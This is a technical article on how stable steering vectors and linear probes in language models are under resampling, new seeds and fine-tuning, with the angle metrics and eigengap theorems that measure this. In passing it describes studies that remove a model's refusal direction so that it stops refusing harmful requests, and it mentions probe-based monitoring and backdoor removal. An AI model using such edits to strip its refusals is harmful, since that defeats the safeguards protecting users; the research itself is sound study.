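# How stable steering directions and linear probes are under resampling, new seeds and fine-tuning

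## What directions and probes are, and what could make them change

For each token (a word or a piece of one), each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called the activation. In current open models, this vector has several thousand entries. Researchers have found that many properties of text correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of these vectors. For example, activations lie further along one direction when a request is harmful, and further along another when the text is in French. A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts such a property from the activation. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations, or remove from them, to change the model's behaviour. Researchers estimate both from a particular set of examples, with a particular method, on one version of one model. A direction is stable to the extent that the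 vector, or what researchers can do with it, stays the same when any of these changes.

The practice goes back to image classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of images showing a concept, such as stripes, from those of random images. They called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a "concept activation vector". Even a random set of images yields some vector, so they repeated the training, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts with consistent results. The best-known case in language models is refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found one such direction in each. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it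 made the model refuse harmless ones.

Most of this work takes its activations from the residual stream. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models, each token starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token, and every layer then adds something to it. If x is the vector at the start of a layer, the layer first adds the output of its attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the output of a small feed-forward network (MLP):

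x̃ = x + Attn(x), x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The residual stream is this running sum. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every possible next token. A vector added to the sum at layer 12 is still in it at layer 20 unless the layers in between cancel it, so the residual stream is a convenient place both to measure and to intervene.

### Four ways to get a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. One runs the model on examples with the concept and on examples without it, averages the activations of each group at a chosen layer and token position, and subtracts:

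v = μ₊ − μ₋

Dividing v by its length gives the direction. Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute one such vector for each layer and each token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They then selected one vector by testing how well each removed and induced refusal on a further 32 prompts of each kind. Their refusal direction therefore depends on both the averaging and the selection, and new prompts could change the result of either step.

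A logistic probe is a classifier that assigns to an activation h the probability σ(w·h + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). Fitting chooses the weights w and the offset b to match these probabilities to the labels, usually with a penalty that keeps w short. The direction of w is the probe direction, and in general it differs from the difference of means. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why with a two-dimensional example. Suppose truth and an unrelated feature lie along two directions at an oblique angle to each other, and the statements vary independently in both. The unrelated feature averages out of the difference of means, leaving the truth direction. Logistic regression instead tilts w away from the unrelated feature, because that feature interferes with the classification. With unlimited data and the same covariance matrix Σ in both classes, w points along Σ⁻¹(μ₊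 − μ₋). The two methods then agree exactly when the difference of means is an eigenvector of Σ, for instance when the spread within the classes is equal in every direction.

The third method takes pairs of examples that differ in the concept, subtracts one activation from the other within each pair, and applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences. The first principal component is the unit vector along which the differences vary most. Similar versions of this method can give different directions. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a version that first subtracts the average difference from each pair's difference. This removes the shift that all pairs share, so the first component describes how the pairs differ among themselves. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) instead multiplies each difference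 by +1 or −1 at random. This brings the average close to zero but keeps the shared shift as a source of variance, and if the shift is large, the first component captures it. In both versions the sign of the result is arbitrary, so one needs labelled examples to decide which direction means "more of the concept".

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train, without labels, to rebuild activations from a learned dictionary. Training also pushes it to use only a few entries at a time. Each entry, or SAE feature, has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The product of the encoder vector and the activation determines how strongly the feature is active. The SAE scales the decoder vector by that strength and adds it to the reconstruction. The decoder vector counts as the feature's direction. People or other language models later work out what a feature stands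 for from the texts that activate it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Raising it drove the model's text towards the bridge.

### Reading and steering

Reading an activation h with a direction d means projecting h onto d. The score is the dot product d·h, so changes in h perpendicular to d don't affect it. The AUC is the usual measure of how well these scores separate two classes. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, and chance is 0.5. For example, 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts form 10,000 pairs, and if the harmful prompt scores higher in 9,400 of them, the AUC is 0.94. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if every score rose by the same amount, but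 a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would begin to raise false alarms.

Steering either adds the direction with some strength α, replacing h by h + αd, or projects it out, replacing h by h − (d·h)d, which leaves the activation with no component along d. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at a single layer and projected it out at all layers. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that these two uses do not involve quite the same object. The effect of adding a vector depends on its length, but projecting it out depends only on the line it lies on, so v, 3v and −v all give the same result. Two estimates can therefore be interchangeable for projecting out and still have quite different effects when added.

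### What can vary, and what stays fixed

The least drastic reason for two estimates of a direction to differ is resampling, where the examples are new but the model, layer and method stay the same. Both vectors are in the same coordinates, so the angle between them is meaningful. They differ because of sampling error, or because the two sets of examples do not represent quite the same concept. Sampling error can matter in practice. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) consider the share of a class's inputs for which a concept vector pushes the prediction towards that class. This share may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5, meaning no consistent influence, in the next, depending on which random images serve as the contrast.

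The estimator's random seed can also change while the model and examples stay fixed. A difference of means has no seed. A logistic probe with a penalty on its weights has exactly one best solution, so the seed matters only if the fitting procedure is random and stops before reaching that solution, as the stochastic solver in the original software for concept activation vectors may do. SAE training can end at many different solutions, and the random starting values influence which one it reaches.

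When a model is retrained with a new seed, its coordinates change even though the architecture and training data stay the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows why for the last layer, where the probability of the next token y in context x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), with λ(x) the activation and γ(y) a vector for the token. Replacing γ by Aγ and λ by A⁻ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix and A⁻ᵀ is its inverse transpose, leaves every product λ(x)·γ(y) unchanged, so the model's predictions don't change either. Training depends on the vectors only through those predictions, so it doesn't favor one set of coordinates over another.

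Such a transformation can also change the angles between directions. Yao and colleagues note that it changes a steering vector and a probe in opposite ways. Suppose both are (1, 1) and the first coordinate of every activation is doubled. The steering vector must then become (2, 1) to produce the same shift as before, and the probe must become (½, 1) to give the same scores. The two vectors were parallel and are now 37° apart, although the model still computes the same function. Comparing directions across model seeds therefore requires a map between the two models' activation spaces.

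Finally, later training starts from the existing weights. A chat or specialised model usually keeps the architecture and tokeniser of the model it came from, so researchers can give both models the same tokens and compare their activations on each prompt. The new model starts with the original model's coordinates, but training may change what they represent.

Besides these four sources, an analyst's deliberate choices can also change a direction. Lee and colleagues hold that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only if it states the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. For example, a "gender" direction computed from word pairs such as king and queen may differ from one computed from sentences about nurses because they represent different things, even if both are stable.

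### Three meanings of "the same direction"

Park and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "linear representation". A concept may be a one-dimensional subspace, something a linear probe can measure, or something one can change by adding a vector. Each meaning gives a different way to test whether two estimates are the same. The tests are, respectively, whether they span the same line (or, for several directions at once, the same subspace), whether they give the same scores on the same inputs, and whether steering with them has the same effect on behaviour.

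A toy model with two-dimensional activations is enough to distinguish the three. Every harmful prompt has the activation (1, 0), and every harmless one has (−1, 0). The later layers compute a refusal score, the first coordinate minus the second, and the model refuses when this score is above zero. It therefore refuses harmful prompts, which score 1, and answers harmless ones, which score −1. We then steer the harmless prompt by adding each of three vectors to its activation with strength 2.

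| Vector | Angle to p | Reading on harmful / harmless | AUC | Refusal score of the harmless prompt after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = (1, 0) | 0° | 1 / −1 | 1 | 1 (refuses) |
| q = (1, 1) | 45° | 1 / −1 | 1 | −1 (answers) |
| t = (0, −1) | 90° | 0 / 0 | 0.5 | 1 (refuses) |

The vectors p and q are indistinguishable as probes on these prompts because the prompts never vary in the second coordinate. Steering with p changes the refusal score, but steering with q doesn't, because q raises both coordinates equally. The vector t is at right angles to p and useless as a probe, yet steering with it has exactly the same effect on the refusal score as steering with p.

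The line can also stay the same while the readings change. Suppose further training moves all French prompts by 3 along the first axis, and half of each class is French. The class means are now (2.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). Their difference is still (2, 0), so the difference-of-means direction has not changed. But a harmless French prompt now scores 2 and a harmful English one scores 1, and the AUC of p drops from 1 to 0.75. If training instead leaves these activations unchanged but makes the later layers compute refusal from another token, the line and the readings both stay the same, but adding p has no effect.

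In real models too, directions that detect a concept equally well can differ in how well they steer. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared extraction methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. Linear probes and differences of means detected concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.940 and 0.942. Both scored low on steering, with 0.098 for the probes and 0.239 for the differences of means on a scale from 0 to 2. Marks and Tegmark found a wider gap. They shifted the activations of false statements in LLaMA-2-13B along a truth direction and measured how much more the model tended to label them as true. A score of 0 meant no change, and 1 meant the model was as confident in them as in true statements. A logistic probe trained on statements about cities scored 0.13 and the difference of means 0.77, although the two classified the test statements about equally well.

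These distinctions matter for how people use directions. An organisation that monitors a model with a probe would like to keep the probe when the developer updates the model. Otherwise it must collect labelled prompts, extract activations and refit the probe for each release. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied four base models, each of which had at least two successors within months. The organisation needs the probe's readings to remain valid, and a rotated direction is not in itself evidence that they don't.

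An unchanged direction does not guarantee that steering will keep its effect. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) removed the refusal direction from the weights of five models, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 0.90 to 0.06. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised the rate to 0.61, even though across their experiments fine-tuning restored on average only 0.4% of what the edit had removed.

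Researchers often speak of "the refusal direction" as a fact about a model, like its number of layers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. These directions point different ways, but steering with any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Whether that model has one refusal direction or eleven depends on which of the three meanings is intended.

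## Measuring the angle between two directions or subspaces

Two estimates of a direction lie on the same line if the angle between them is 0° or 180°. Researchers usually report the cosine of that angle. For vectors v and u it is

cos(v, u) = v·u / (‖v‖ ‖u‖)

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways. It ignores length, so two steering vectors with a cosine of 1 can still differ in strength. High cosines also correspond to larger angles than one might expect: 0.98 means 11°, and 0.87 means 30°.

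### Chance levels

In two dimensions, a third of random pairs of directions have a cosine of 0.5 or more, but in thousands of dimensions almost none do. If the axes are rotated so that v lies along the first one, the cosine is the first coordinate of the unit vector u. The squares of u's d coordinates sum to 1, so if u is equally likely to point anywhere, each square is 1/d on average. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. This is 0.051 for the 384-dimensional text embeddings in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), and 1/64, or about 0.016, for activations with 4,096 dimensions. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact density of the angle θ, which is proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). This density is already close to a normal curve in five dimensions.

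In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from the zero expected by chance, even though the vectors are 84° apart. Such a value is good evidence that two estimates have something in common, but not that they are the same direction.

The cosine expected by chance is higher when one searches for the best match among many directions. Cai and colleagues also derive the smallest angle expected among n random directions. For 16,384 directions in 4,096 dimensions, a plausible size for an SAE dictionary, their formula gives a largest cosine between any two of about 0.09.

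Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so directions estimated from them are more likely to point some ways than others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements in Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 dimensions. They estimate that their data effectively occupy fewer than 200. If the variance were spread evenly over 200 dimensions, the cosine between two directions computed from meaningless labels would have a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with 0.011 if it were spread evenly over all 8,192. A safer baseline is therefore to shuffle the labels, recompute the direction from the same activations, and measure the resulting cosines.

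### Principal angles and subspace overlap

Principal angles compare subspaces, such as the span of the first ten principal components. Two subspaces of dimension r have r principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases (perpendicular unit vectors) of the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of the r × r matrix UᵀV.

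With P = UUᵀ and Q = VVᵀ, the matrices that project onto the subspaces, the subspace overlap is

tr(PQ)/r = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θᵣ)/r

The two sides agree because tr(PQ) is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use this sum without dividing by r to compare the subspaces that attention heads read from and write to. They point out that if both subspaces are spanned by vectors from the same orthonormal basis, the sum is the number of basis vectors the subspaces share.

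Because overlap is an average, it can be the same for pairs of subspaces that are related in different ways. Two four-dimensional subspaces have an overlap of 0.75 if they share three directions and are perpendicular in the fourth, but also if they share no direction and all four principal angles are 30°. Someone who wants to keep using a particular direction from the subspace needs to know which case applies, so it is worth reporting the angles as well.

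The expected overlap between two random r-dimensional subspaces is r/d. No axis is special and the trace of Q is always r, so Q averaged over all orientations equals (r/d) times the identity matrix. For ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the expected overlap is 0.0024, and the variance formula of Yamagiwa and colleagues gives a standard deviation of about 0.0003. Attention heads in GPT-2 small have 64 dimensions out of 768, so their expected overlap is 0.083. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against treating random subspaces as a strict null hypothesis, because even the pairing of weight matrices whose overlaps came closest to the random distribution had a noticeably different spread. They would prefer a baseline built from the observed matrices.

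### The sign of a principal component

PCA finds unit vectors v with Cv = λv, where C is the covariance matrix and the eigenvalue λ is the variance along v. If v satisfies this equation, so does −v, and software may return either. If ten runs on redrawn prompts find exactly the same line, but five return v and five return −v, the average cosine over all pairs of runs is −0.11.

One remedy is to take the absolute value of the cosine, which averages 0.012 for random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Another is to use labelled examples to fix the sign of each component before comparing. The absolute value is appropriate only where the sign is arbitrary. The labels determine the sign of a difference of means or a probe, so a negative cosine between two such estimates is a real disagreement.

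When two eigenvalues are nearly equal (a small eigengap), a slight change in the data may also swap or mix their eigenvectors. The first components of two runs can then be at right angles even though the first two components span the same plane in both runs. Subspace overlap does not depend on signs, order or mixing, because P is the same for every orthonormal basis of the subspace.

### The same cosine can mean different things

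A cosine gives a unit of change in every coordinate the same importance. Activations do not vary equally in every coordinate, and this can make the cosine between two probes thoroughly misleading. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and compare two pairs of probes:

| Probe weights | Cosine | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) | 0.98 | 0 |
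| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0.98 |

The probes (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1) differ only in their small weight on the first coordinate, but that coordinate has a variance of 100, compared with 1 for the second. The covariance between their scores is 0.1 × (−0.1) × 100 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 0. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but they differ only in their weight on the second coordinate, which hardly varies. Their scores have a covariance of 100 − 1 = 99 and a variance of 101 each, so their correlation is 99/101.

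The same calculation works for any covariance matrix Σ. Let μ be the mean activation. A score w·h + b differs from its own mean by w·(h − μ), so the covariance between the scores of two probes w and u is

E[wᵀ(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀu] = wᵀΣu

Setting u = w gives the variance of one score, wᵀΣw. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the covariance-weighted cosine:

cos_Σ(w, u) = wᵀΣu / √(wᵀΣw · uᵀΣu)

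This is the correlation between the two probes' scores, so one can compute it by scoring a set of prompts with both probes, without forming Σ. It equals the ordinary cosine when Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) gives the same condition for trusting cosines between word embeddings, where high-variance directions otherwise dominate the result. With probe weights, the problem tends to come from low-variance coordinates instead. Weights on these coordinates have little effect on the scores, so training leaves them poorly determined, and thousands of them can dominate a plain cosine.

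Ying and colleagues, who call the measure "Mahalanobis cosine similarity", tested how well it accounts for transfer between datasets. They trained a probe on each of several kinds of truth and lying and tested it on the others. Most of the plain cosines were close to zero, both for pairs that transferred almost perfectly (a probe trained on definitions had an AUC of 0.99 on empirical facts) and for pairs that did not (a probe trained on sycophantic lies had an AUC of 0.60 on definitions). Across pairs of datasets, the plain cosine explained 56% of the variance in AUC, and the covariance-weighted cosine explained 98%. In simulations with five data distributions, the weighted version explained at least 95%, while the plain one explained between 1% and 55%. The weighted cosine is less useful for predicting transfer than these figures may suggest, because calculating it requires a probe trained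 on the target dataset, and anyone who has the labels for that can measure the old probe's AUC directly.

A close relation is in fact what one would expect. Suppose the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, and their means differ by v. A probe w separates them by w·v/√(wᵀΣw) standard deviations. The best probe is u = Σ⁻¹v, so w·v = wᵀΣu, and dividing the separation of w by that of u gives exactly cos_Σ(w, u). If the best probe separates the classes by 2 standard deviations, its AUC is 0.92. A probe with a weighted cosine of 0.9 to it has an AUC of 0.90, and one with 0.5 has 0.76. (Σ here is the covariance within each class. Ying and colleagues use that of the whole test set, which also contains the difference between the classes and gives somewhat higher cosines.)

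The covariance-weighted cosine is therefore the right measure of whether two probes give the same readings, provided that Σ is computed from the kind of data the probes will run on. If the first coordinate in the example above had a variance of 1 on new prompts instead of 100, the correlation between (1, 1) and (1, −1) would fall from 0.98 to 0. The measure also does not compare thresholds, because correlation ignores the offset and scale of the scores.

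The weighted cosine is the wrong measure for steering. In the toy model of the previous section, the vectors p and q gave identical readings, so their weighted cosine is 1, yet only p made the model refuse. Steering can push activations in directions where the data never vary, and Σ contains no information about the effect of doing so.

### A few very large coordinates

The cosine between two differences of means can depend mostly on a few coordinates, because in many models a handful of residual-stream coordinates take far larger values than the rest. Suppose two mean differences both have an entry of 50 in one such coordinate, while their other 4,095 entries have a typical size of 0.5 and are unrelated. Their cosine is about 0.71, all of it due to that one coordinate. If the large entry is 5 in both vectors on another sample of prompts, the cosine is 0.02.

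Tsatsos ran into this when comparing base models with the reasoning models distilled from them. For each model, he took the difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts, leaving out a different group of prompts in each of eight folds. He then computed the cosine between the two models' vectors in three ways: without scaling, with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation in the base model, and with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation in the model the vector came from.

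| Base model | Scaled by base model | Scaled by own model | Unscaled (range over folds) | Probe weights, scaled by own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.820 | 0.825 | 0.875 (0.63 to 0.99) | 0.714 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.818 | 0.826 | 0.911 (0.84 to 0.99) | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.912 (0.75 to 1.00) | 0.774 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.861 | 0.868 | 0.976 (0.92 to 1.00) | 0.800 |

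The two scaled versions of the cosine never differed by more than 0.013 at the layers Tsatsos used. The unscaled cosines for Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, so the same update appeared to have turned the direction by anywhere from 8° to 51°, depending on the fold. The folds did not all use the same layer, but that cannot be the main reason, because the scaled cosines from the same folds hardly varied. Tsatsos attributes the instability to the very large coordinates and does not interpret the unscaled cosines. The unscaled cosines also tend to understate the change. For Qwen2.5-32B, the unscaled average corresponds to 13° and the scaled average to about 31°.

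Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes differences in variance but not correlations. If the variances of 100 and 1 in the earlier example were along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), both coordinates would have a variance of 50.5. Scaling them would then leave every angle unchanged, and a plain cosine would be as misleading as before.

### How vectors and probes change with the activations

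Suppose an update replaces every activation h by Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a fixed vector. Each class mean changes in the same way, and c cancels when one mean is subtracted from another, so a mean difference v becomes Av. A probe's weights w follow a different rule. To give the old scores on the new activations, the new weights w′ must satisfy w′·Ah = w·h for every h, with the offset adjusted to cancel the effect of c. This requires w′ᵀA = wᵀ, so w′ = A⁻ᵀw.

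| Object | After the update | Comparison that A leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference or steering vector v | Av | v₁ᵀΣ⁻¹v₂ |
| Probe weights w | A⁻ᵀw | w₁ᵀΣw₂ |
| Covariance Σ | AΣAᵀ | |

The two rules coincide only if A is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection), which preserves all angles anyway. Otherwise the mean difference and the probe can rotate by different amounts, as they did when the first coordinate was doubled in the previous section. The probe can even rotate while the mean difference stays the same, so an unchanged mean difference does not guarantee that a frozen probe still works. Suppose the class means differ by v = (1, 0), and the coordinates within each class have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of −1. The best probe is Σ⁻¹v = (1, 1), because adding the second coordinate cancels part of the noise in the first. If an update multiplies the second coordinate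 by 10, the mean difference is still (1, 0), but the best probe becomes (1, 0.1), which is 39° from the old one. The old probe's weighted cosine with the new one is only 0.11, and its AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.53.

Park and colleagues showed that a change of coordinates in the last layer can leave a model's predictions the same. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove the converse, that under mild conditions, if two language models behave identically, an invertible matrix and a shift turn the final-layer activations of one into those of the other. They argue for linear probes because a linear probe remains linear under any such map. Methods tied to individual coordinates do not have this property. In one test, they applied 20 random maps of this kind to synthetic 64-dimensional data. A full quadratic probe, rewritten for the new coordinates, matched its old scores to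 within rounding error. A sparse version, restricted to the 50 terms that had mattered in the old coordinates, did far worse after every map than predicting the average. The proof covers only the last layer, and Lee and Kondor expect weaker or only approximate rules to hold in the middle layers, where most probes are used.

The rule for probes also assumes that training does not depend on the coordinates. The usual penalty on the length of w does depend on them, so a penalised probe retrained after the update will not be exactly A⁻ᵀw. This matters for the last column of the table of Tsatsos's results, where the probe weights of base and distilled models have cosines of 0.71 to 0.80, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the mean differences under the same scaling. Some of this gap may reflect the different transformation rules. But two penalised probes can differ even when the underlying directions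 agree, and Tsatsos did not measure how much two probes trained on the same model differ. He therefore treats the probe figures as lower bounds on agreement. Training two probes on separate halves of the prompts for one model would provide this baseline.

The weighting in the table for mean differences, v₁ᵀΣ⁻¹v₂, is harder to use than the one for probes because it needs the inverse of Σ. That inverse does not exist when there are fewer prompts than dimensions, so one has to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ first. The choice of covariance also matters. Park and colleagues proposed a similar "causal inner product" that uses the covariance of the model's output vectors for tokens instead of its activations. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested whether that weighting helps transfer concept vectors between languages in 17 models. It beat an unweighted alignment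 in 50.3% of comparisons. A control matrix with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors beat the unweighted alignment in 51.0%, so the test gives no reason to prefer Park and colleagues' matrix.

Probe readings can be compared without choosing coordinates. If h and h′ are the activations of the old and new models on the same prompt, one can score h with the old model's probe and h′ with the new model's probe, then correlate the scores over many prompts. Each dot product uses a probe and an activation from the same model, so the correlation does not depend on how either model's coordinates are scaled or rotated.

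## When a gap between eigenvalues guarantees a stable subspace

The eigengap is the distance between the eigenvalues of the chosen principal components and all the others. It largely determines how far those components can turn when the prompts or the model change. Several theorems guarantee that a subspace turns only slightly if its eigengap is large compared with the change in the matrix. These theorems apply to directions that are eigenvectors or singular vectors, such as the principal components of activations or of differences within pairs, but not to probe weights or to a difference of means, whose sampling error follows a simpler rule.

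### The two-dimensional case

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances λ + g and λ. The covariance matrix M is diagonal, its eigengap is g, and its first eigenvector is (1, 0). New prompts or further training then introduce a covariance of ε between the coordinates (semicolons separate the rows):

M = [λ + g, 0; 0, λ]

M̂ = [λ + g, ε; ε, λ]

A unit vector (cos θ, sin θ) is an eigenvector of M̂ if multiplying it by M̂ produces no component at right angles to it. That component is ε cos 2θ − (g/2) sin 2θ, which is zero when

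tan 2θ = 2ε/g

With ε = 0.1, the first eigenvector turns by 5.7° if g = 1, by 31.7° if g = 0.1 and by 45° if g = 0. The angle depends only on the ratio of ε to g, so multiplying all activations by a constant doesn't change it. When g = 0, even a tiny ε gives 45°, because every vector in the plane is then an eigenvector of M. The choice of (1, 0) as the first eigenvector was therefore arbitrary, and ε alone determines which vector comes first.

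### The Davis–Kahan theorem

For the general case, let M be a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, and let M̂ = M + E be the matrix after a symmetric change E, with eigenvalues λ̂₁ ≥ … ≥ λ̂_d. The norm ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which E stretches any vector. For a symmetric matrix, this is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The theorem that Chandler Davis and William Kahan published in 1970 bounds the angle θ between v, the j-th eigenvector of M, and v̂, the j-th eigenvector of M̂:

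sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / min |λ̂ᵢ − λⱼ|, with the minimum over all i other than j

The denominator compares an eigenvalue of the old matrix with eigenvalues of the new one. This is awkward in statistics, where M is usually the unknown covariance of the whole population and M̂ the covariance of a sample. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version in which the gap δ involves only M:

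sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/δ, where δ = min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁)

For the first eigenvector, δ is simply λ₁ − λ₂.

The proof is short for a single eigenvector. Write λ and λ̂ for the j-th eigenvalues of M and M̂. Since M̂v̂ = λ̂v̂ and M = M̂ − E,

(M − λI)v̂ = (λ̂ − λ)v̂ − Ev̂

By Weyl's theorem, no eigenvalue moves by more than ‖E‖, so each term on the right has length at most ‖E‖, and their total length is at most 2‖E‖. On the left, v̂ = cos θ · v + sin θ · w, where w is a unit vector perpendicular to v. Multiplying by M − λI sends v to zero. It sends w to a vector of length at least δ, because w is a combination of the other eigenvectors of M, whose eigenvalues all differ from λ by at least δ. The left side therefore has length at least δ sin θ, and the bound follows. The same argument with the roles of the two matrices exchanged proves the original theorem. The equation is then (M̂ − λI)v = Ev, which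 contains no shifted eigenvalue, so the factor 2 disappears, but the gap involves both matrices.

In the two-dimensional example, ‖E‖ = ε = 0.1:

| Gap g | Actual turn | Original Davis–Kahan bound | Bound with the gap of M only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7° | 5.7° | 11.5° |
| 0.1 | 31.7° | 38.2° | none (2‖E‖/δ = 2) |
| 0 | 45° | none | none |

A sine is never greater than 1, so a value of 2 on the right-hand side excludes no angle. The second version is informative only if ‖E‖ is less than half the gap. Weyl's theorem implies that, under this condition, the upper and lower eigenvalues cannot move far enough to meet.

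No constant smaller than 2 is always correct, even when g = 1. Yu, Wang and Samworth show this with a two-dimensional example, in which a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 changes to one with entries 2 − η and 2, for a tiny η. Here ‖E‖ = 1 + η and δ = 2, so the bound is 1 + η. The first eigenvector moves from one axis to the other, so the sine of the angle between the old and new eigenvectors is exactly 1.

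For the span of the first r eigenvectors, the relevant gap is δ = λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁. Differences among the first r eigenvalues do not matter. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses the version for the largest principal angle θᵣ:

sin θᵣ ≤ 2‖E‖/(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁)

Every vector in the old subspace is within θᵣ of the new subspace, so this bound matters to anyone who wants to keep a particular vector. The bound also implies a subspace overlap of at least 1 − (2‖E‖/δ)². If the change is a tenth of the gap, the overlap is at least 0.96 and no principal angle exceeds 11.5°.

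### Wedin's theorem for singular vectors

Researchers often compute principal components from a matrix A that has one row per prompt and one column per coordinate. Such a matrix is rarely square, so it has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … instead of eigenvalues. Its right singular vectors are the principal directions if the average of each column is zero. Per-Åke Wedin extended the Davis–Kahan theorem to this case in 1972. If Â = A + E has singular values σ̂₁ ≥ σ̂₂ ≥ …, the largest principal angle between the spans of the first r right singular vectors satisfies

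sin θᵣ ≤ ‖E‖/(σᵣ − σ̂ᵣ₊₁)

whenever the denominator is positive. The same bound holds for the left singular vectors. No singular value moves by more than ‖E‖ either, so the right-hand side is at most ‖E‖/(σᵣ − σᵣ₊₁ − ‖E‖), and again the change has to be smaller than half the gap.

Yu, Wang and Samworth also give a version that uses only the singular values of A:

√(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θᵣ) ≤ 2√r (2σ₁ + ‖E‖)‖E‖/(σᵣ² − σᵣ₊₁²)

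This version can be very weak for activations, because a few very large coordinates may make σ₁ much larger than the other singular values. Suppose the first three singular values are 100, 10 and 5, r is 2, and ‖E‖ is 0.5. Wedin's bound limits the turn to 6.4°, while this version only limits its sine to 3.8, which rules out nothing because a sine never exceeds 1.

Subtracting A from Â makes sense only if their rows correspond, as they do when two versions of a model process the same prompts. When the prompts are new, the rows don't correspond, so one has to compare covariance matrices and use Davis–Kahan.

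Wedin's theorem also applies to weights. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses it to explain why a short fine-tuning run on clean data gives a usable reference subspace. After T steps with learning rate η, the accumulated weight change is proportional to ηT times the average gradient. Multiplying a matrix by a number does not change its singular vectors, so the size of the update does not affect the subspace. The subspace's stability depends on how large the noise in the average gradient is relative to the gap between the expected gradient's singular values. In the paper's experiments, the leading directions settled within two gradient steps.

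### Nearly equal eigenvalues

The main practical consequence is that a subspace can be stable even when the individual eigenvectors spanning it are not. Let M be diagonal with entries 10, 9.9 and 1, and let E have 0.1 in every off-diagonal position, so that ‖E‖ = 0.2. Adding E to M turns the first eigenvector by about 32°, because the gap between the first two eigenvalues is only 0.1. Nearly all of this turn stays within the plane of the first two eigenvectors. The plane itself turns by only 0.9°, because a gap of 8.9 separates its eigenvalues from the third. The theorem limits the plane's turn to 2.6° but gives no limit for the first eigenvector alone.

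Within the span of eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue, M is a multiple of the identity matrix and has no preferred axes, so even a small E determines which vectors the software returns. This means we can't justify calling the first one "the direction" for a concept, even if the span is very stable. The choice of vector also affects the scores. In the example, scores along the old and new first eigenvectors have a correlation of about 0.85 under the original covariance, because the second direction contributes to the new scores and varies almost as much as the first.

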